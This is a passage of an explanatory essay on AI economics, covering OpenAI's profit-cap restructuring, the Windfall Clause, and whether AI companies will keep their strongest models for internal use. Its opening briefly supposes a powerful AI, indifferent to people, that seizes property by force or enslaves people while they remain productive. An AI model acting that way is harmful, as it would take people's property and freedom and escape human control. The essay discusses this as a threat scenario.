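Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal. He suggests that people might pay it to reduce any harm it did them, such as pollution. But they could pay it only if they owned something it wanted, and the AI may prefer to take that by force. He also argues that even an AI that enslaved people would keep them healthy and educated if that made them more productive. This holds only while their work is worth more than their upkeep.

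The model shows that a powerful AI that is indifferent to people wouldn't necessarily take everything. It is much less reassuring about an AI that can do all the work itself, as superintelligence with good robots eventually would.

### OpenAI's profit cap

If people stay in control and money still matters, the owner of a superintelligence could make larger profits than any company ever has. OpenAI planned for this in 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" company under its non-profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

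OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps and completed the change that October. Altman's letter said that they had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong AI companies. Competition does make enormous profits less likely. But if investors had thought such profits impossible, the caps would have cost them nothing, so removing them was valuable only if there was some chance of exceeding them. (Altman also wanted a simpler structure, and ordinary shares are easier to sell to the public.)

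*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, compares what OpenAI's non-profit had before and after the restructuring. The non-profit gave up a stake of about 2% and the right to all profits above the caps. In return it received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

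OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old caps or the warrant, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a fair exchange. Leaving the warrant aside, suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to $2 trillion in total.

| Total value OpenAI eventually creates for its owners | Non-profit's share under the old caps | Non-profit's share now |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
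| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the non-profit does much better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary company, and much worse if OpenAI builds something that captures a big part of the world economy. The caps existed mainly for the second possibility. Mowshowitz titled his commentary on the exchange *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, and he doubts that OpenAI will honour the warrant.

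The restructuring also changed who could sell a human-level AI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could choose not to commercialise it at all. *Not For Private Gain* notes that this exclusion is gone. It also raises the concern that the warrant gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed to caution, because the non-profit benefits from it only once the share price has risen tenfold.

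Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued for $150 billion over the company's move away from its original form. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The OpenAI Foundation has become America's largest charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. It had owned its new stake for only two months by then. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but it gave no timetable when it announced this.

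### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar promise that any AI company could make. A company would agree to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large compared with the world's output. They suggested rates that work like income tax bands. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed with a full report for GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford.

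| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. It gives away about $488 billion in total and keeps more than 90% of its profit.

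The proposal relies on companies signing while such profits still look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of reaching that level by 2060, the promise would cost about $650 million in today's terms. That was about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor in the United States, gave away in 2015. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the $650 million covers all future years and Gilead's donations covered only one.

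By the same logic, the promise becomes harder to get as AI improves. If the chance of success were 50%, the promise would cost 50 times as much, about $32 billion. A company that signed might also struggle to raise money if investors could back a rival that hadn't signed.

Governments could tax the profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better. But a tax needs a political majority, and each government would probably spend most of the money at home. A company could sign the clause on its own and send money to countries with no AI industry to tax.

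No frontier company is publicly known to have signed the clause. The Windfall Trust, a project described by the Future of Life Institute, continues the idea. It would put part of the profits into a fund in which everyone on Earth had a share. Payments might start when one company earned 1% of the world's output.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic has instead pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, while the Windfall Clause would require nothing from a company with Anthropic's current profits. If Anthropic made $5 trillion in a year and paid it all to shareholders, the fund would get $250 billion, about half of what the clause would require. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of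 their wealth, Fortune (2026) reports.

These promises are worth something only if someone can enforce them and money still buys things. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably couldn't stop a company from deliberately breaking it. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a court order to pay as easily as it could take other people's land.

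## How would deployment change as models improve?

A company could gradually keep more of its AI to itself by releasing each model a little later, or by selling only weaker versions, even while its total sales kept growing. AI researchers disagree about how far this will go.

### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other technology companies or non-profits. The interviewers found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

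Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field read the transcripts and recorded the reasons people gave. The team used Claude to classify each person's overall view, giving it one anonymised transcript at a time. The options were that the person expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, expected public release, gave a conditional answer, or had no clear view.

Seventeen of the 25 people in the study expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Someone could expect this trend and still expect companies to sell many strong models.

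Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants whose answers were clear enough to count, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Most participants used "internal" to mean that the company wouldn't sell or publish the model, though it might still share it with a government.

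| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Research needs the scarce compute | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| A government might step in | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
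| Customers have expertise that the company lacks | 4 |
| Secrets would leak or others would rediscover them | 3 |

The counts measure how often each reason came up, and one person could give reasons on both sides. The revenue count also includes people who thought no company could hold back while its rivals were selling. A start-up founder in the study thought researchers overestimate how secretive companies will be because they think mostly about superintelligence, while their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

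This sample may not represent AI researchers in general, because most of those invited didn't take part, and many who did already worked on self-improving AI or knew people who did. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nobody independently repeated Field's coding to check it. Even if the 20 people with clear answers had been a random sample, ten out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

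The interviews are also more than a year old. Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold since then, so withholding a model would now cost it far more in sales, but its models have also become much more useful for research. The study is most valuable as a list of reasons well-informed people find persuasive.

### From published weights to internal use only

Three of the six people with mixed answers expected different companies to make different choices. A single company can also choose among several degrees of openness and use more than one at a time.

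The most open choice is to publish a model's weights. The company earns nothing directly from the copies other people run, so publishing suits a company that is behind its rivals or has another business that benefits. Such a company loses few sales and lowers the prices its rivals can charge. If it caught up with the leaders, it would have more sales to lose and would probably begin to sell its best model instead, as Meta has begun to do.

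General API access is most profitable when rivals sell something nearly as good, and when customers can find uses for the model that its maker can't. A company with such rivals would lose customers by withholding its model, without keeping the technology from anyone. A frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". This lack of expertise becomes a weaker reason to sell access as models improve.

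Once a model can do a whole job reliably, the company might sell only finished products. A tax program, for example, could prepare a customer's return but accept no other requests. Kantrowitz argues that selling products makes most sense when several companies have equally good models. Buck Shlegeris also argues that companies have an incentive to sell applications because applications earn higher margins, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Rivals would also learn less from a finished tax return than from unlimited answers to their own questions.

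Restricting access makes sense when an ability is dangerous if misused but worth a great deal to a few buyers, as with Mythos Preview. Suppose 100 approved customers would each pay $20 million a year. Opening the model to everyone would bring in another $1 billion but add $1.5 billion in safeguard and expected legal costs, so the company would make $500 million more by keeping access restricted. That would change if a rival began selling the same ability openly, because the approved customers would no longer pay as much.

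A company could also delay releasing the model while using it internally. The cost depends on how soon rivals will catch up. A one-month delay uses up a third of the time in which the company could sell the best model on the market if rivals are three months behind, and all of it if they are one month behind. The delay is worthwhile only if a month of exclusive use is worth more than the lost sales, which becomes more likely as AI speeds up research.

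The company could keep its best model to itself and sell a smaller one trained on the best model's answers. A PhD student in the study expected this because large models are expensive to serve and rivals can distil them. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the compute for each job and customers pay a third as much, the company would earn more than three times as much per chip, given enough customers. A company short of chips might therefore prefer to sell the smaller model even if it didn't want to keep the larger one secret. This works less well once a rival offers something as good as the larger model.

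A company profits most from keeping a model for internal use only when the model's work there is worth more than any customer would pay, and the company can cover its costs without customers. A former frontier company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, customers would have to pay ten times the cost of the compute to match that value. But that return is probably limited to the company's best research projects. If each additional project is worth less, as in the earlier model of a company with 100 units of compute, the company would still sell some of its capacity.

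### Selling older models at a high price

A company with no close rival could charge a high price for an older model and keep its newest for itself, so it might not sell its best model even though it could charge a lot for it.

Suppose every model costs $3 a job to run. A company's newest model is worth $60 a job to customers, its older model $50, and the best rival model $20. The rival charges $3, so its customers gain $17 on each job. The company has to give customers at least that gain, so it can charge up to $33 for the older model or $43 for the newest, making a profit of $30 or $40 a job. It can therefore withhold its newest model and still make three-quarters of the profit it would make by selling it.

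Now suppose the rival releases a model worth $50 and still charges $3. The company can no longer make any profit on its older model, because customers can get an equally good one at cost. Withholding its newest model still costs it $10 a job in lost profit, but that is now all the profit it could make from sales. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing could hardly go without that profit for long.

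One rival is enough to cause this. If five companies had similar models and all kept them private, any one of them could start selling and have the whole market to itself.

One possible reply is that all five companies might decide not to sell, even without an agreement. Suppose a service costs $10 million to set up and would earn a single seller $100 million before that cost. If several companies sold it, competition would eliminate their earnings, so each would lose its $10 million. All five would therefore be better off if none sold than if all did.

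However, each company could make $90 million by being the only seller. It would hold back only if it expected the others to respond by selling too, and that threat isn't very believable because each of them would lose $10 million by doing so. Each company also has another reason not to wait, since the first seller may keep customers after equally good products appear, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

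A company can sell old models at high prices while it has a large lead, but a group of equally advanced rivals would struggle to do the same. The calculation also leaves out companies that don't need sales.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. By then OpenAI had effectively become a commercial enterprise, in Sam Altman's words "to pay the bills" (Fortune, 2024). SSI planned to avoid this by selling nothing until it had built superintelligence. Its website promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

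A writer at The Information objected that investors normally expect some plan for making a profit, and suggested that SSI's backers treat their money as a philanthropic donation. OpenAI had once told its own investors something similar. Investors backed SSI anyway, as they had OpenAI. According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a report by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people. Nvidia provided $5 billion of that in July 2026, along with priority access to its next generation of hardware.

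In November 2025, Sutskever sounded less sure of SSI's original plan to go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered, "Maybe." He liked being free of daily market competition, but said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because he thought it would be valuable for the most powerful AI to be "out there impacting the world".

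He said that people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He had therefore come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he expected the company to release it in stages.

Sutskever also described superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job quickly. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor partly by doing the work. If he is right, a company that kept its AI in the laboratory would prevent it from learning much of what it needed.

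When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". He thought SSI could compete with much richer companies because they use so much of their compute and their engineers' time to serve customers. Patel replied that OpenAI was reported to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised by then. The gap has since grown, and SSI's entire $8 billion would pay for less than three months of compute at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

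In July 2026 an investor said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) discussed the possibility late that month, but FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration by 26 November. FutureSearch gave SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance of doing neither until the end of 2028.

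SSI is good evidence that investors will put billions of dollars into a company with nothing to sell, at least if they trust its founder. It is weaker evidence that such a company can keep up with the leading AI developers, since outsiders have seen none of its work.

### The releases forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes a more gradual move towards secrecy. Its scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

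| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain does |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Releases Agent-1 after rivals match its previous public model |
| Late 2026 | Releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper |
| January 2027 | Keeps Agent-2 private and uses it for AI research |
| March 2027 | Develops Agent-3 and keeps it private too |
| July 2027 | Releases Agent-3-mini after rivals launch strong models |
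| September 2027 | Has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, in private use |

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it mainly wants to use the model for research. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. Only a small group of staff, a few dozen American officials and foreign spies know everything it can do. The public gets nothing new from OpenBrain until July, when the company releases a model weaker than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

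Competition determines when OpenBrain releases its models, but not always how good they are. When rivals catch up with its products, it releases a model just good enough to regain the lead. By September, the company's best internal model is far stronger than anything the public can use.

Real companies kept releasing strong models during 2026, as the scenario predicted. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, so a restricted launch came earlier than in the scenario. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared this launch with OpenBrain's treatment of Agent-2 and predicted that companies would increasingly withhold their best models.

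In April, Anthropic's releases seemed closer to the AI 2027 scenario than they did by June. AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that withholds Agent-2 and leaves its customers waiting about six months, after which they get only a weaker version of Agent-2's successor. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview openly and released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to the public nine weeks later.

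The most likely explanation for the difference is that no real company has had OpenBrain's lead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's forecasts for 2025. It found that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it put the leading American company zero to two months ahead of its closest rivals. A company two months ahead can't keep a model private for six months without expecting to lose customers.

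It would also have more sales to lose than OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026, a level Anthropic had passed by the third quarter of that year.

The unreleased models that Mills describes could be the beginning of something closer to the scenario, or they could be ordinary new models in the months before release. *AI 2027* places its long period of secrecy in 2027, when AI is doing much of OpenBrain's research, so events up to December 2026 can't show whether that part is right.

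### How long companies use models before release

One way to check whether companies are becoming more secretive is to measure how long they use their models before releasing them. This is difficult because companies rarely publish the dates and it isn't obvious when to start counting. A company may finish the main stage of training, then keep improving the model for months while staff use several unfinished versions.

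GPT-4 has the clearest record. OpenAI finished its main training about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Shlegeris, and had it available internally for six months. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test the model.

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Shlegeris counts ten months from November 2023, when an early version existed under the name Q*, to that release. Staff probably used the finished model for less time than that before it was released.

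The records for 2026 are less complete. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, says that staff used several versions "throughout late-stage training". Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, but neither company said for how long.

Maheshwari and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before it was announced, while Shlegeris puts it at about a month. Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after the announcement, so the public could first use a model of that class at least 13 to 15 weeks after it became available internally.

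| Model | Start of the count | Time until public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal availability | 6 months |
| o1 | Early version known to exist | 10 months |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Internal use | Not published |
| Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | Internal availability | At least 13 to 15 weeks |

Companies keep some models internal for longer than the public record shows. In mid-2026 OpenAI was still limiting even its own staff's use of a general-purpose model, about two months after announcing that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes months of internal use as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

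Shlegeris believes that competition has shortened the delay before release since GPT-4, and that OpenAI could probably no longer wait seven months to release a leading model. The available dates fit this, but there are too few to establish a trend, and those for Mythos Preview include an unusual period of restricted access. He expects the delay to grow again if one company uses AI to speed up its research and pulls clearly ahead.

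The gap in ability between the models a company uses itself and the ones it sells depends on the speed of research as well as the delay before release. If research became ten times as fast, a delay of less than three weeks would leave the public as far behind as a six-month delay used to. Companies could therefore keep to their usual release schedules while their internal models became much stronger than the ones they sold.

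Measuring this gap would require information about ability as well as dates. The rules on internal use in California and the EU don't specify what companies must tell the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies explain how their internal models differ from their public ones, and report test scores after every major internal update and at least every 90 days.

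Companies might object that these reports would warn competitors about new models well before release. Charnock and colleagues think a company could give sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publish some of them after a short delay. But if the delay could last until the company released the model, the public would never hear about a model that the company kept for itself.
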